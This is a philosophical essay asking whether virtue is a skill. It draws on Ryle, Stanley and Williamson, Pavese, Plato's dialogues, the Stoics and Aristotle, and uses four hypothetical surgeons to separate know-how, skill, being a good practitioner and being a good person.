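# Skill and Excellence in Virtue Ethics: Is Knowing How Enough to Be Good at Something?

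## Knowing how, being good at something, and being good

Virtue ethics is the part of moral philosophy that starts from the character of a good person, while rival approaches start from rules of conduct or the consequences of actions. Character means a person's lasting pattern of desire, feeling, choice and action. A virtue is a settled excellence of a person, such as honesty, courage or justice. Since antiquity, philosophers have tried to explain virtues by comparing them with practical skills such as medicine, carpentry or navigation. Dougherty (2020) observes in *The Importance of Roles in the Skill Analogy* that almost all the ancient philosophers relied on this comparison to some degree. The view that virtues are skills, or are best understood by comparison with skills, is now called the skill model. Schuster finds it in Plato, Aristotle and the Stoics, and again in a group of philosophers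 writing since 2000.

Comparing virtue to skill is appealing because people get better at both with training, and some virtues seem to require skills. Stanley and Williamson (2017), in *Skill*, mention tact, which takes skill in human relations, and justice, which takes skill in assessing competing claims. But a skilled person can use the skill to do great harm, and it is much harder to see how someone could do harm with honesty or justice. Some philosophers conclude that skill lacks something that virtue has, and others that people who use their skill for bad ends are less skilled than they look.

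### Four surgeons

Suppose four surgeons trained together and learned to remove gall bladders. The retired surgeon has developed a permanent tremor. She can explain each step and tell a trainee what is about to go wrong, but she can no longer do the operation herself. The half-hearted surgeon can do it as well as anyone in the hospital but often does not try. The mercenary surgeon does it superbly every time, but he recommends it to patients who don't need it because each operation earns him a fee. The conscientious surgeon operates just as well, cares what happens to her patients, and knows when not to operate.

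The retired surgeon has lost the ability to operate, but she still has know-how, which is knowledge of how to do something, whether or not one can presently do it. A skill is a learned ability to reach a certain kind of result reliably and flexibly. Digestion is not a skill, because nobody learns it. A trainee who gets through one operation by luck lacks reliability, and one who can cope only with textbook anatomy lacks flexibility. Pavese (2026), in *Skill*, the opening chapter of her book *The Practical Mind*, adds that a skilled person must be able to get the result intentionally. In one of her examples, Susie believes that her smoking annoys John, when what really annoys him is her having something on her lips. She succeeds whenever she tries to annoy him, but she is wrong about why, so her very dependable ability to annoy him is not a skill.

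The mercenary surgeon plainly has the skill, but that doesn't settle whether he is a good surgeon. When we call someone a good practitioner, we rate not only their proficiency, as we do when we call them good at an activity, but also how they use it and how they relate to the activity. A nurse can therefore tell her family, without contradicting herself, that he is very good at surgery but not a good surgeon. This distinction is important to Dougherty, who thinks the old comparison between virtue and skill likens the virtuous person to someone who is good in a role that involves skill, not to someone who merely has the skill. In his dissertation, *Skill and Virtue after 'Know-How'*, he describes people who are good in such roles as committed to a craft that partly defines who they are.

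Being a good person involves more than being a good surgeon. A conscientious surgeon may be a bully at home, or cheat her brother out of an inheritance, and still be a good surgeon. It is less clear whether the half-hearted surgeon is good at surgery, since he has both the knowledge and the ability. In ordinary speech, we can say he is because of what he can do when he tries, or say he isn't because patients can't usually expect that from him.

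### Why knowing how may not be enough

Know-how can outlast ability. In his 2003 address *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Snowdon imagines that the chef Raymond Blanc loses his arms in a car accident. Blanc can no longer make an omelette, but anyone who wants to learn to make one should still consult him, and it is hard to deny that people know how to do what they can teach. Ability can also exist without know-how. Snowdon's Martin can do fifty press-ups in a row, which makes him stronger than most people but not more knowledgeable. A man in a room he has not explored can leave by an obvious door, but he does not know how to get out until he notices it.

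Snowdon admits that the word "able" is ambiguous. A violinist with a broken arm cannot play the Brahms concerto now, but in another sense she can, since she knows the piece and her arm will heal. Pavese handles such cases by separating a general ability from the ability to act in particular circumstances. An injured footballer keeps his skill while he cannot use it, whereas a small child whom an adult lifts up to the basket can sink the ball without any skill at basketball. By this test, a surgeon with a broken wrist is still good at surgery, but one with a permanent tremor is not, even if they know exactly the same things. Snowdon also explains why people miss the gap between knowing how and being able. For someone with normal capacities, ignorance is often the only obstacle, so learning how is enough to make them able.

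There is a weaker kind of know-how than Blanc's. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, whose work set off the modern discussion, wrote in 1940 that having read the textbooks he knew how to swim "in a certain sense". He added that no one would say he really knew how unless he usually succeeded in the water, as Dougherty (2020) recounts in *Gilbert Ryle and the Ethical Impetus for Know-How*. The retired surgeon has much more know-how than Ryle's reader of textbooks because she once did what she now only explains, though neither of them could take over an operation today.

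Know-how also comes in degrees. Pavese remarks that many mediocre painters know how to paint, but not well enough to count as skilled. Similarly, someone who has learned how the pieces move, and perhaps two openings, knows how to play chess but may lose to everyone at the club. Pavese identifies having a skill with knowing how, so in her usage this player has some chess skill. But she compares "skilled" with "tall". Every basketball player has some height, but only those above the standard for the context count as tall. So even a philosopher who equates know-how with skill can hold that knowing how to do something isn't enough to be good at it. Because the standard depends on the context, the best player in a school may be one of the worst in a tournament.

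### Ryle on intelligent performance

Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, argued that a good chess player must differ from a poor one in more than how many truths he knows about chess. He imagined a clever player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and can recite them on demand, but still plays stupidly. One might object that he had the maxims only by rote, and should have attended to the relevant one when he needed it. Ryle answered that a stupid player may fail to see which maxim fits the position, or may see it and not know how to apply it. Another maxim about how to apply maxims would only raise the same difficulty again.

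Ryle turned this into a general argument. Suppose an action is intelligent only because the agent has first considered the right rule intelligently. That considering then needs earlier intelligent considering behind it, and so on, so nobody can ever begin. Snowdon objects that the regress depends on an extra premise, that inner thought gets its intelligence in the same way as outward action. One could deny this and still hold that outward actions get their intelligence from inner thought. The objection seems fair, but it does not save the doctrine, which Snowdon also rejects for the simpler reason that people often see at once what to do and act, intelligently or stupidly, without thinking first. For example, a surgeon who clamps a bleeding vessel does not deliberate beforehand.

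For Ryle, the intelligence of an action lies in how it is done. A graceful dancer makes no movements beyond those of the dance. But performing correctly is not enough. In a passage of *The Concept of Mind* (1949) quoted in full in *Skill, Drill, and Intelligent Performance* (Bäckström and Gustafsson 2017), Ryle observed that a well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal performs its tricks flawlessly, yet nobody calls either intelligent. The skilful person is "ready to detect and correct lapses", improves on successes and learns from the example of others. Mere habit involves none of this. Drill produces habits, in which each performance is a replica of the one before, whereas training makes pupils into judges of their own performance. Ryle's army recruit learns to march by drill, but someone has to teach him to read a map. A child who can only recite the multiplication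 tables from beginning to end has barely begun to learn them, since a child who has learned them can also say how many toes six people have.

Ryle granted that skills contain habits, and the two can be hard to tell apart from the outside. Pavese cites people with ideomotor apraxia, a disorder that commonly follows a stroke in the dominant left hemisphere. They may be unable to make the sign of the cross when asked, yet make it without trouble on entering a church. She concludes that they have plausibly lost the skill and kept the habit. If that is right, one good performance is weak evidence of skill, since a surgeon who operates by habit will look skilled until something unusual happens.

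"Care" is ambiguous here. Ryle's careful performer pays attention to what he is doing and tries to get it right, and the mercenary surgeon does exactly that during every needless operation. Small (2017) points out in *Ryle on the Explanatory Role of Knowledge How* that Ryle discussed the intelligence of an action and its motive in separate chapters, and a skilful action may have a bad motive. The half-hearted surgeon, by contrast, has trouble with Ryle's test. On the days when he does not try, he can correct his lapses but lets them pass. Whether he is "ready" to correct them depends on whether the word describes what he would do if he bothered or what he actually does.

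### Skill as a disposition to know

As Cath's *Knowing How* (2019) explains, later philosophers took two claims from Ryle, that know-how is not a kind of knowledge of facts and that it is some kind of ability or complex disposition. For a long time hardly anyone questioned them. Pavese's *Skill in Epistemology II* defines the opposing position, intellectualism, as the view that to know how to do something is to know a true answer to the question of how one could do it oneself. Stanley and Williamson revived intellectualism in 2001 and extended it to skill in a later paper. They propose that to be skilled at an activity is to have a disposition to form knowledge appropriate for guiding particular performances of it.

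Stanley and Williamson have in mind the kind of knowledge a skilled fencer gains during a bout about when to attack, or a cook has about whether the soup is ready, which is nothing like the chess player's stock of maxims. For evidence they turn to research on cricket, where the ball may reach 160 kilometres an hour and swerve both in the air and off the ground. Advanced batsmen judge its path from the movement of the bowler's arm and hand before the ball is released. Researchers have found that novices and skilled players differ in how they pick up this information, as do skilled and elite players. The finding fits the theory well but hardly rules out Ryle's view, since he would also expect a good batsman to notice more than a bad one.

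The best-known objection to any intellectualist view concerns novelty. When a surprising complication arises, an expert surgeon can adjust her scalpel in a way that a novice who has read the same journals cannot. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus concluded from such cases that experts no longer follow the rules they learned with, and that reasons therefore do not guide what they do. Stanley and Williamson reply that this does not follow, because a reason need not be a general rule. They argue that the expert's skill gives her new knowledge as she operates, about this particular vessel and cut, that no book could have contained.

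The theory also explains why strength is not skill. Two lifters who use the same technique are equally skilled even if one can press 100 pounds and the other 150, because they know the same things about how to grip the bar and when to use full force. The theory also allows for degrees of skill. A person can improve by coming to know the relevant facts faster, by learning more of them, or by getting better information. Someone can be better in one of these ways and worse in another. For example, one surgeon may notice more than a colleague but take longer to do it, and there is no formula for deciding which of them is better.

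If a steady hand is like strength, the theory has the odd consequence that the retired surgeon has lost no skill, because she still knows where the blade should go when she watches a colleague operate. Some may accept that. Others will suspect that the theory describes a good judge of surgery rather than a good surgeon. But Stanley and Williamson do say that motor abilities are plausibly dispositions to know, so the tremor may have reduced her skill after all.

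Stanley and Williamson accept that a person can display a skill by failing on purpose. For example, only a very skilled player can lose deliberately without appearing to. Skill is in this respect a two-way power, an ability that can produce either of two opposite results, as medicine can heal or poison. In Pavese's examples, a housebuilder who turns down a commission is no less skilled, while a person who refuses to give when generosity requires it does not count as generous. Pavese traces this contrast to Aristotle. Riley (2017), in *What skill is not*, argues that someone may be characteristically set against using her skill, and even against forming the knowledge that would guide it, and still be skilled. If so, skill cannot be a disposition to form that knowledge.

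A remark elsewhere in Stanley and Williamson's paper suggests a reply. A glass in hard packing is still fragile, although it would not break if someone struck it. Similarly, an aversion to surgery might keep a disposition from showing without removing it. Riley considers four replies to his objection and finds that none of them saves the theory. The important question seems to be whether a person's settled unwillingness only blocks the disposition, as the packing does, or means that the person lacks it. Anyone who says it only blocks the disposition has already decided that being skilled and caring about the activity are different things.

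Ryle and his opponents can both call the mercenary surgeon highly skilled, because neither side defines skill as having a good purpose. Their dispute therefore matters less to his case than one might expect. The two sides are also closer than the usual labels suggest. Small places Ryle midway between intellectualism and its opposite, and Bäckström and Gustafsson argue that Ryle's good tennis player is thinking in the act of playing. All of them expect a skilled person to judge the situation at hand.

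Stanley and Williamson count knowing *whether* to do something as part of skill, as when a good conversationalist knows whether to interrupt. They also note that such phrases can be about what a person ought to do or about what would work. Knowing whether to operate may therefore mean knowing whether the operation would succeed, or knowing whether the patient ought to have it. If surgical skill includes knowing who ought to have an operation, a surgeon who cannot tell is to that extent worse at surgery. But the mercenary surgeon knows that the patient does not need the operation and operates anyway. His fault is then not a lack of surgical knowledge, unless, as Socrates was inclined to think, knowledge that does not affect a person's conduct is not really knowledge.

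### Caring, ends and unfamiliar situations

The Greek philosophers who began this argument had their own terms for it. *Techne*, translated as "skill", "craft" or "art", covered flute-playing and carpentry but also medicine and the art of war. *Arete*, the word behind "virtue", means excellence in general, so a horse or a knife could have *arete* as well as a person. *Phronesis*, or practical wisdom, is excellence in judging what to do in order to live well as a whole. How *techne* relates to *episteme*, the usual word for knowledge, is a fraught question, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* says that Plato and Aristotle are not easy to classify as intellectualists or opponents of intellectualism.

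Philosophers who compare virtue with skill disagree about whether excellence requires caring about the activity, and so about whether a half-hearted surgeon can be an excellent one. Ryle changed his mind about virtue over this question. In 1945 he took virtue to be a kind of know-how. By 1958, as Dougherty reports, he held that a person can be proficient at tennis without caring about it, but that nobody knows the difference between right and wrong without caring about it. In 1972 he concluded that it is awkward to classify virtue as knowledge at all.

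They also disagree about ends. The mercenary surgeon chooses his means perfectly but aims at the wrong thing. On one view, health is the end of surgery itself, so he fails as a surgeon. On another, surgical skill doesn't include the choice of ends, so he fails only as a person. The underlying question is whether any skill could teach a person which ends are worth pursuing, or whether that takes practical wisdom of some other kind.

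The remaining dispute is about unfamiliar situations. Skill includes flexibility, but a surgeon who handles a surprising complication is still in an operating theatre, where she has worked for years. It is an open question how much of a conscientious surgeon's judgment and honesty would carry over to a field hospital with forty wounded and enough blood for six, or to a committee that wants her to sign off misleading figures.

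## The Socratic and Stoic view that virtue is a kind of expert knowledge

Socrates (c. 470–399 BC) wrote nothing, and we know him mainly through dialogues by his follower Plato in which he is the leading speaker. In one of these, the *Gorgias*, an Athenian named Callicles teases him for always talking about cobblers, cooks and doctors (Dougherty quotes the passage in *The Importance of Roles in the Skill Analogy*). Socrates kept mentioning such people because he thought being good is like being an expert. On the usual reading, he held that good people know something that bad people don't, and that whoever has this knowledge will act well. The mercenary surgeon would then know surgery but lack the knowledge that makes people good.

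### What experts can do

Experts can explain what they are doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Episteme and Techne* points to a passage of the *Gorgias* in which Socrates distinguishes medicine from a knack picked up through experience. A doctor has studied the nature of the body and can give the cause of each thing he does, while someone with a knack knows only what has worked before. In the *Charmides*, Socrates proposes to question a doctor to find out whether what he says is true and what he does is right. Plato's *Laws* contrasts the slave doctor, who goes by experience and gives no reasons, with the doctor who treats free citizens and tells them why they need the treatment so that they will cooperate. The slave doctor laughs at him for trying to turn his patients into doctors.

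Experts can also teach, because they can explain what a pupil has to understand, and they succeed more reliably than other people. Most decent people fall short of this standard. A man may act bravely for years without being able to say what courage is or teach it to his sons, and without expert knowledge he has no answer to a clever speaker who tells him that running away is sensible. Annas, whose *Virtue as a Skill* (1995) helped to revive the comparison between virtue and skill, argues that the ancients were more interested in this grasp of principles and ability to justify one's actions than in practised habit.

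### Wrongdoing as miscalculation

The obvious objection is that people often know what is best but do something else. In Plato's *Protagoras* (1924 translation), Socrates attributes this objection to people in general, who, he says, think of knowledge as a slave that anger, pleasure, pain, love or fear can drag about. Asked why a man drinks what he knows will make him ill, they answer that pleasure overcame him.

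Socrates first asks what makes such a pleasure bad. People call it bad only because of the disease and poverty that come later, which bring pain and shut out other pleasures. Likewise, they call military service and surgery good, although both hurt, because safety and health come later. So by their own account, "good" means pleasant and "bad" means painful, once we count all the consequences.

Socrates then replaces "pleasure" with "the good". If pleasure is the good, a man overcome by pleasure does what he knows to be bad because the good overcame him. This sounds ridiculous, and Socrates thinks it can only mean that the man has accepted a greater evil in exchange for a smaller good. Nobody who saw the two amounts correctly would agree to that, so he must have misjudged them. Things look bigger when they are close, so tonight's wine looks bigger than tomorrow's headache. An art of measurement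 would correct for the distance. Plato has Socrates conclude that what people call being overcome by pleasure is ignorance. Courage is also a kind of knowledge, since cowards refuse to go to war because they are wrong about what is dreadful.

The argument succeeds only if people judge everything on one scale. Suppose a man wants revenge and knows it will cost him more pleasure than it brings. He has calculated correctly but wants something other than pleasure. Socrates repeatedly invites his imaginary opponents to name some other good, and they can't. But Protagoras began by saying that some pleasures are not good, and many readers will agree with him. The comparison with eyesight also raises a problem. A surveyor who has measured a distant tower knows how tall it is, but it still looks small. A nearby pleasure may likewise still attract someone who has calculated correctly. Socrates says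 that the art of measurement would make the appearance powerless, but his opponents doubt this very claim.

The mercenary surgeon's conduct is harder to explain as a miscalculation than the drinker's. He plans his needless operations calmly, and he may never suffer for them. Socrates would have to show that cheating patients makes the surgeon's own life worse, and he can't show this with the art of measurement if it measures only pleasure and pain.

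### Why other goods depend on knowledge

A second argument, which does not mention pleasure, comes from the *Euthydemus*, in the 1924 volume of *Plato in Twelve Volumes*. Talking to a boy called Cleinias, Socrates argues that goods benefit us only if we use them. A carpenter who has all his tools and plenty of wood but does no carpentry gains nothing from them. We must also use goods rightly, since using a thing wrongly does more harm than leaving it alone. In carpentry, knowledge of carpentry produces right use. Socrates infers that knowledge also produces the right use of wealth, health and beauty.

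Socrates concludes that someone without sense is better off poor than rich, weak than strong, and even cowardly than brave, because such a person will do less and so make fewer mistakes. The things we call goods are greater evils than their opposites when guided by ignorance, and greater goods when guided by wisdom. In themselves they are worth nothing, so only wisdom is good and only ignorance is bad.

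A person can also use surgical skill well or badly. A few pages later, Plato has Socrates say that no knowledge of how to make things, including medicine and money-making, benefits us unless we also know how to use what it makes. Even knowing how to turn rocks into gold would be worthless if we didn't know how to use gold. So the mercenary surgeon is worse off for operating so well, because a clumsier surgeon would have fewer patients to exploit. Socrates can admire craftsmen and still deny that their knowledge makes them good, because the knowledge he wants is knowledge of how to use all the other kinds.

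The argument about misuse is convincing, but it is less clear that knowledge alone secures right use. A carpenter who knows how to cut a joint may cut it carelessly because he wants to go home, so carpentry supports the conclusion only if we assume that the carpenter wants to do good work. Socrates also counts bravery among the things that an ignorant person can misuse, although in the *Protagoras* he treats courage as knowledge. He may mean only boldness here, which does not require knowledge.

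### The runner who runs slowly on purpose

If virtue is like a skill, it should be possible to misuse it. Plato's *Hippias Minor* (1926 translation) explores this possibility. Hippias, a travelling teacher who once went to Olympia wearing only things he had made himself, thinks that Homer's Achilles and Odysseus are opposite kinds of men, one truthful and the other a liar. Socrates asks him who could lie most reliably about three times seven hundred. An ignorant man who tried to lie might give the right answer by accident, whereas Hippias, who is good at arithmetic, could give a wrong one every time. So the person best able to lie about arithmetic is also the person best able to tell the truth about it.

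Hippias protests that deliberate wrongdoers are worse, and that the law punishes them more severely. Socrates asks him about running. To run slowly in a race is to run badly, but someone who runs slowly on purpose is a better runner than someone who can't help it. A wrestler who lets himself fall is better than one whose opponent throws him. We would rather have a voice that sings out of tune on purpose, and feet that limp on purpose, than ones that do so against our will. The doctor who harms a patient's body on purpose knows more medicine than the one who does so by mistake. Socrates then moves from skills to justice:

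1. Justice is a power of the soul, or knowledge, or both.
2. So the soul that has more power and knowledge is the more just, and the better.
3. When this soul does something unjust, it does so on purpose, while the worse soul does so because it can't do otherwise.
4. A good man is a man with a good soul.
5. So the man who does wrong on purpose, "if there be such a man", is the good man.

Hippias says he cannot agree, and Socrates replies that he can't agree with himself either. The argument depends heavily on its first step, which Aristotle later rejects by answering that a virtue is a settled state and not a two-way power. Someone who accepts the first step but rejects the conclusion must find a flaw elsewhere. The phrase "if there be such a man" suggests that Socrates would question whether anyone does wrong voluntarily.

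### The guard who could steal

The other puzzle comes from the first book of Plato's *Republic* (1930 translation), where Polemarchus says that justice means giving everyone their due, by which he means helping friends and harming enemies. Socrates treats this as the description of a skill and asks what the skill is for. A doctor is best at helping friends and harming enemies when they are ill, and a pilot when they are at sea. Polemarchus suggests that the just man is most useful in war, and in peacetime in business partnerships. But a builder is a better partner for laying bricks, and someone who knows horses is a better partner for buying one. Polemarchus is left with the safekeeping of money that nobody is using, which implies that justice is useful only when other things are not in use.

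Socrates then raises a worse problem for Polemarchus, which is that the same skill can serve opposite ends. The boxer who is best at landing a blow is also best at guarding against one. Whoever knows best how to prevent a disease can also spread it most secretly. A good guardian of an army is good at stealing a march on the enemy. So if the just man is an expert at guarding money, he is also an expert at stealing it. Socrates jokes that Polemarchus must have got this idea from Homer, who admired Odysseus's grandfather for his gifts in theft and perjury. Polemarchus says he no longer knows what he meant.

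The argument shows only that the just man *could* steal well. It doesn't show that he is a thief, any more than a bank's security chief is one because he may know better than anyone how to rob the bank. But it does show that being just can't consist in this expertise alone, since a thief might have it too. Paul Shorey, the translator, thinks the fallacy is deliberate here, as it is in the *Hippias Minor*.

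Soon afterwards, Socrates treats skills differently. He asks whether musicians can make people unmusical through music, or horsemen can make people bad with horses through horsemanship. Polemarchus says they cannot, and agrees that the just cannot make people unjust through justice. Yet a music teacher could surely ruin a pupil on purpose. We can make the two passages consistent by distinguishing between practising a skill and using what it has taught us. The *Gorgias* offers some support for this, since Socrates says there that a genuine skill aims at the good of whatever it looks after. On this distinction, a poisoner uses medical knowledge but does not practise medicine, and neither does the mercenary surgeon when he removes a healthy gall bladder.

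### Nobody does wrong willingly

Socrates could give a bolder answer, that no one who knows what is good does wrong anyway. In the *Protagoras*, everyone present agrees that no one willingly goes after what he thinks is bad. If they are right, the man described in the last step of the *Hippias Minor* argument does not exist.

Knowledge of the good might be the one skill that its owner cannot misuse. A runner who slows down on purpose does so for a reason outside running, such as saving her strength for the final or letting her daughter win. Being good at running doesn't settle whether she should run fast today, so whether she uses her skill depends on what else she wants. But suppose someone knows what is best for her, all things considered, and wants it, as Socrates thinks everyone does. She has no other aim that could give her a reason to choose something worse. This seems the best case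 for thinking that the right knowledge is enough.

One problem is that Socrates has to say the mercenary surgeon does not know he is doing wrong. The surgeon would say he does, and he could pass an exam in medical ethics. If Socrates replies that this can't be real knowledge *because* the surgeon acts against it, he has made his view true by definition. He needs an independent test, and his best one is the test he proposed for doctors, which is to ask questions and see whether the answers are consistent. Some wrongdoers would contradict themselves, but it is hard to believe that all of them would.

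Blame also becomes hard to justify. If all wrongdoing comes from ignorance, the mercenary surgeon and an honest colleague who misreads a scan both need teaching, and we seem to have no reason to treat the mercenary more harshly. The comparison with crafts is also weaker, because people can misuse medicine and arithmetic but not the knowledge Socrates is now describing. Xenophon, another follower who wrote dialogues about Socrates, gives him a more cautious view of practical skills. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Xenophon's Socrates says that some landowners know how to improve their estates but are unwilling to do it, and that knowledge brings no profit without care and diligence. This view allows for the half-hearted surgeon, who knows what to do but does not bother.

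### Did Plato think that virtue is a skill?

Many scholars, including Terence Irwin and Martha Nussbaum, take Plato to model moral knowledge on skill. Roochnik (1998), in *Of Art and Wisdom*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same arguments. If moral knowledge were like a skill, he argues, it would face insurmountable difficulties and be impossible. Since it is possible, it is not like a skill. On his reading, Plato raised these difficulties to show the limits of technical knowledge, and wrote dialogues instead of treatises because the wisdom he wanted is not technical. Roochnik told Marshall in an interview in *arcadian wisdom* that no expert can master human life, which contains "too much variability, contingency and sheer madness". He added that his is a minority view.

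Roochnik's reading fits the *Hippias Minor*, where Socrates rejects his own conclusion, better than it fits the *Protagoras*. In the *Protagoras*, Socrates says that an art of measurement would save our lives, although he puts off saying what kind of art it is. Roochnik's conclusion also doesn't follow from the puzzles. They show that something is wrong with treating virtue as a skill that works in both directions, but one could respond by looking for a skill that doesn't. Plato knew that comparing virtue to a skill was open to challenge. Tsouna (2022), in *Socrates and Critias Debate the Technê Analogy*, studies a passage of the *Charmides* in which Critias disputes the comparison. Critias points out that calculation produces nothing comparable to a builder's house. Socrates answers that calculation still has a subject, odd and even numbers. So a skill need not have a separate product, a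 point that became important to the Stoics.

### The Stoic skill of living

Zeno of Citium founded the Stoic school in Athens around 300 BC. Whatever Plato intended, the Stoics said outright that virtue is the skill of living. They also accepted the conclusion of the *Euthydemus* that wisdom, or virtue, is the only good. Klein (2014) explains in *Of Archery and Virtue* that for them a happy life consists only of virtue, so bad luck can't spoil it. In their view, health and wealth are not goods, though it is usually right to pursue them. Zeno called them "promoted", remarking that people use this word for a king's officials but never for the king.

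However, luck affects the results of many skills. A carpenter with good wood who makes a bad table has failed as a carpenter, but a doctor may do everything right and lose the patient, or blunder and see the patient recover. Greek philosophers called skills like medicine *stochastic*, from a word for aiming. In the *Euthydemus*, Socrates says that wisdom never fails in its results, which looks false if the skill of living is like medicine.

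Cicero's dialogue *De Finibus* (*On Ends*, 45 BC; 1931 translation) gives the Stoic answer through the example of an archer. His ultimate end is to do everything he can to aim straight. Hitting the mark is "to be chosen" but not "to be desired". If a gust of wind carries the arrow away, he has still achieved his end. Similarly, if the conscientious surgeon has done all she should and her patient dies of a clot that nobody could have foreseen, she has lost nothing that belongs to living well.

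This is an odd description of archery. People value medicine because they value health, and archers normally want to hit something. Carneades, an ancient critic of the Stoics, insisted that every skill is concerned with something outside itself. If virtue consists in trying to get health and wealth, he argued, these must be worth having for their own sake, and virtue can't be the only good. Klein thinks that Carneades was the first to compare virtue with archery, and that Cicero's archer is part of the Stoic reply, meant to show how a Stoic *differs* from ordinary archers. Most modern commentators take the passage as a straightforward comparison, and the Latin may be corrupt. But the next lines support Klein well, because Cicero's Stoic speaker says there that wisdom is less like navigation or medicine than like acting and dancing. The end of dancing is the dancing itself, so wind can't make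 a dancer miss it as it can make an archer miss a target.

The comparison with dancing still doesn't make clear why a wise person should take trouble over health and safety. A comparison with games explains this better. Playing golf well consists in trying to get the ball into the hole, so a golfer has to try even though a ball in a hole is worth nothing. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus, whom Klein quotes, said that Socrates at his trial was like a man playing ball, where the ball was prison, exile and poison. Socrates took great care to play well without caring about the ball itself.

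This is admirable in Socrates, whose own life was at stake, but more troubling in a surgeon. Klein accepts that a fully rational Stoic doctor would do everything in her power to cure her patient but would not desire the cure, because desiring it would require the false belief that it is a good. Most patients hope their surgeon wants them to recover, and would find it strange that their recovery matters to her skill only as the hole matters to golf. The Stoics can reply that they do rank health above sickness and that she will work just as hard. But a conscientious surgeon also cares what happens to her patients, and on the Stoic view that part of her attitude needs correcting.

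Even dancing is not a perfect match, as the Stoics saw. A single well-made step does not contain the whole art of dancing, whereas in their view every right action contains the whole of virtue. Virtue also needs a lifelong steadiness that other skills don't. And because a dancer can stumble on purpose, the comparison deals with luck but not with the puzzle of the *Hippias Minor*. The Stoics relied on their theory of emotion to address that puzzle. Cicero's speaker describes grief, fear, lust and delight as nothing more than foolish opinions. If he is right, passions do not overpower knowledge, because a passion is itself a mistake about what is good, which a wise person does not make. On this view, a surgeon who grieves over a patient she could not save is mistaken about what is good.

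## How Aristotle separates skill from virtue

A generation before Zeno founded the Stoic school, Plato's pupil Aristotle (384–322 BC) denied that virtue is a skill. He compared the two as often as Socrates did, and his favourite example was medicine. He thought that people become just by acting justly, as they become builders by building, but that virtue and skill are different kinds of thing. He argues for this in the *Nicomachean Ethics* and in the *Metaphysics*, which deals with the most general features of reality. Philosophers who reject the skill model today often repeat his arguments, as Dougherty notes in *The Importance of Roles in the Skill Analogy*.

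### A correct sentence and a just act

If people become just by doing just things, they must do just things before they are just. But someone might object that anyone who does just things is already just, as anyone who writes correctly is already literate. Aristotle answers that a person can write a correct sentence by chance, or because somebody told them what to write. They are literate only if they write it from their own knowledge of grammar, so even a skill takes more than the right result. Similarly, a child who gives back a toy because her father told her to has done a just thing without yet being just.

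Aristotle then adds that virtue takes more again. What a skill produces has its goodness in itself, so it is enough if the product turns out a certain way. But people act justly or moderately only if they also meet three conditions:

1. They know what they are doing.
2. They choose the act, and choose it for its own sake.
3. They act from a firm and unchanging character.

Aristotle says that only knowledge matters for having a skill, while for having a virtue it matters little or not at all and the other conditions are all-important. He is directly rejecting Socrates, but he can't mean that virtue needs no understanding, since he later makes practical wisdom necessary for it.

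Echeñique (2018), in *Another Dissimilarity between Moral Virtue and Skills*, illustrates the conditions with a man who refuses an enormous chocolate cake. If he thinks the cake is poisoned, his refusal isn't temperate. If he refuses only to please his girlfriend, he is really choosing to please her, and might have eaten the cake if she had been away. If this is the only time in his life that he refuses, he hasn't acted from a temperate character.

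Echeñique thinks that, for Aristotle, the conditions matter because the agent's state of mind is part of what makes the act good, and not only because people who meet them are more likely to do the right thing next time. A writer's state of mind, however, adds nothing to the sentence. If an ape at a typewriter happened to produce a faultless English sentence, it would be as good as a grammarian's. But if a man hands his creditor an envelope of money, believing that it contains a love letter, his act lacks something that an honest repayment has, even though the creditor has been repaid. Other scholars see a milder contrast in the passage. J. A. Stewart took Aristotle to mean that a work of skill has merit only if its maker had knowledge, and that virtue requires this and more. Echeñique's reading seems better here, because Aristotle says elsewhere that chance can produce the same things as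 skill, including health.

However, Aristotle is comparing a product with an act. If we compare one act with another, the difference shrinks. A surgeon who guesses where to cut may leave his patient as healthy as a careful surgeon would, but nobody who knew he had guessed would say that he operated well. Sarah Broadie regards the remark about products as an unnecessary overstatement, as Birondo (2021) reports in *Aristotle and Expertise*.

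Firmness of character doesn't separate virtue from skill very clearly either. Dougherty points to a passage where Aristotle compares a good person in misfortune to a general who makes the best use of the army he has, and to a shoemaker who makes the best shoe from the leather he is given. Skilled people are steady too, or we wouldn't call them skilled. But they are steady in how well they do something when they try, while a just person also tries consistently.

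The remaining requirement is to choose the act for its own sake. This seems to me the wrong thing to demand of a skill, because a surgeon may operate just as well for the fee as for love of the work.

 

Choosing an act for its own sake can sound self-absorbed. A generous woman who pays a friend's rent wants him to keep his home, which is a result beyond the payment itself. Aristotle can reply that she chooses the act as help for a friend, not for thanks or a favour in return, and that wanting the result is part of choosing to help. This is a good reply, but it means that virtuous people care about results as much as craftsmen do, which is a problem for Aristotle's next argument.

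### Making and acting

In the sixth book of the *Ethics*, Aristotle says that making "has an end other than itself", while in acting the end is to act well. A builder, for example, builds for the sake of the house. Aristotle infers that skill concerns making and not acting. Practical wisdom concerns acting, so it can't be a skill.

Aristotle's account of activities helps to explain the difference between skill and virtue. Baker (2020), in *Aristotle on the Nature and Politics of Medicine*, discusses Aristotle's example of slimming. A doctor slimming a patient aims at a slim body that does not yet exist, and once it exists she has to stop, because continuing the same treatment would starve him. Seeing has no such stopping point, since someone who sees already has what seeing is for. Acting well is like seeing, because people never reach a point where they have produced enough justice and can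 stop acting justly.

Dancing and flute-playing are a problem for this argument because they leave no separate product. Aristotle knew of such skills. At the start of the *Ethics*, he says that some ends are activities and others are products apart from the activities. Baker notes that Aristotle gives horse-riding as the end of the skill of riding, and Dougherty quotes a passage where he lists the flute-player beside the sculptor as someone with a skill. So if making requires a separate product, not all skill is a matter of making.

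Aristotle can't save the distinction by calling the tune the flute-player's product, because the tune exists only while she plays it, and by that standard a just act has a product too. A more promising defence starts from his remark that a product is never an end "in the unqualified sense", whereas good action is. Even if dancing is its own end, a dancer can ask whether to dance tonight when her child is ill. She can't ask in the same way whether to act well tonight, because in answering the first question sensibly she is already trying to act well. This defence works, but it replaces the original argument with the claim that virtue differs from dancing because its end covers the whole of life. A Stoic could accept that claim and still call virtue the skill of living.

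Alternatively, making and acting may be two aspects of the same deed. When the mercenary surgeon takes out a gall bladder, he makes well, because the wound will heal cleanly, and acts badly, because he is cheating a patient. This reading fits his case and doesn't depend on whether a skill leaves a product, but it doesn't prove that there is no skill of acting. Annas, whom Birondo quotes, thinks the whole distinction is artificial and contrary to Aristotle's own usage elsewhere.

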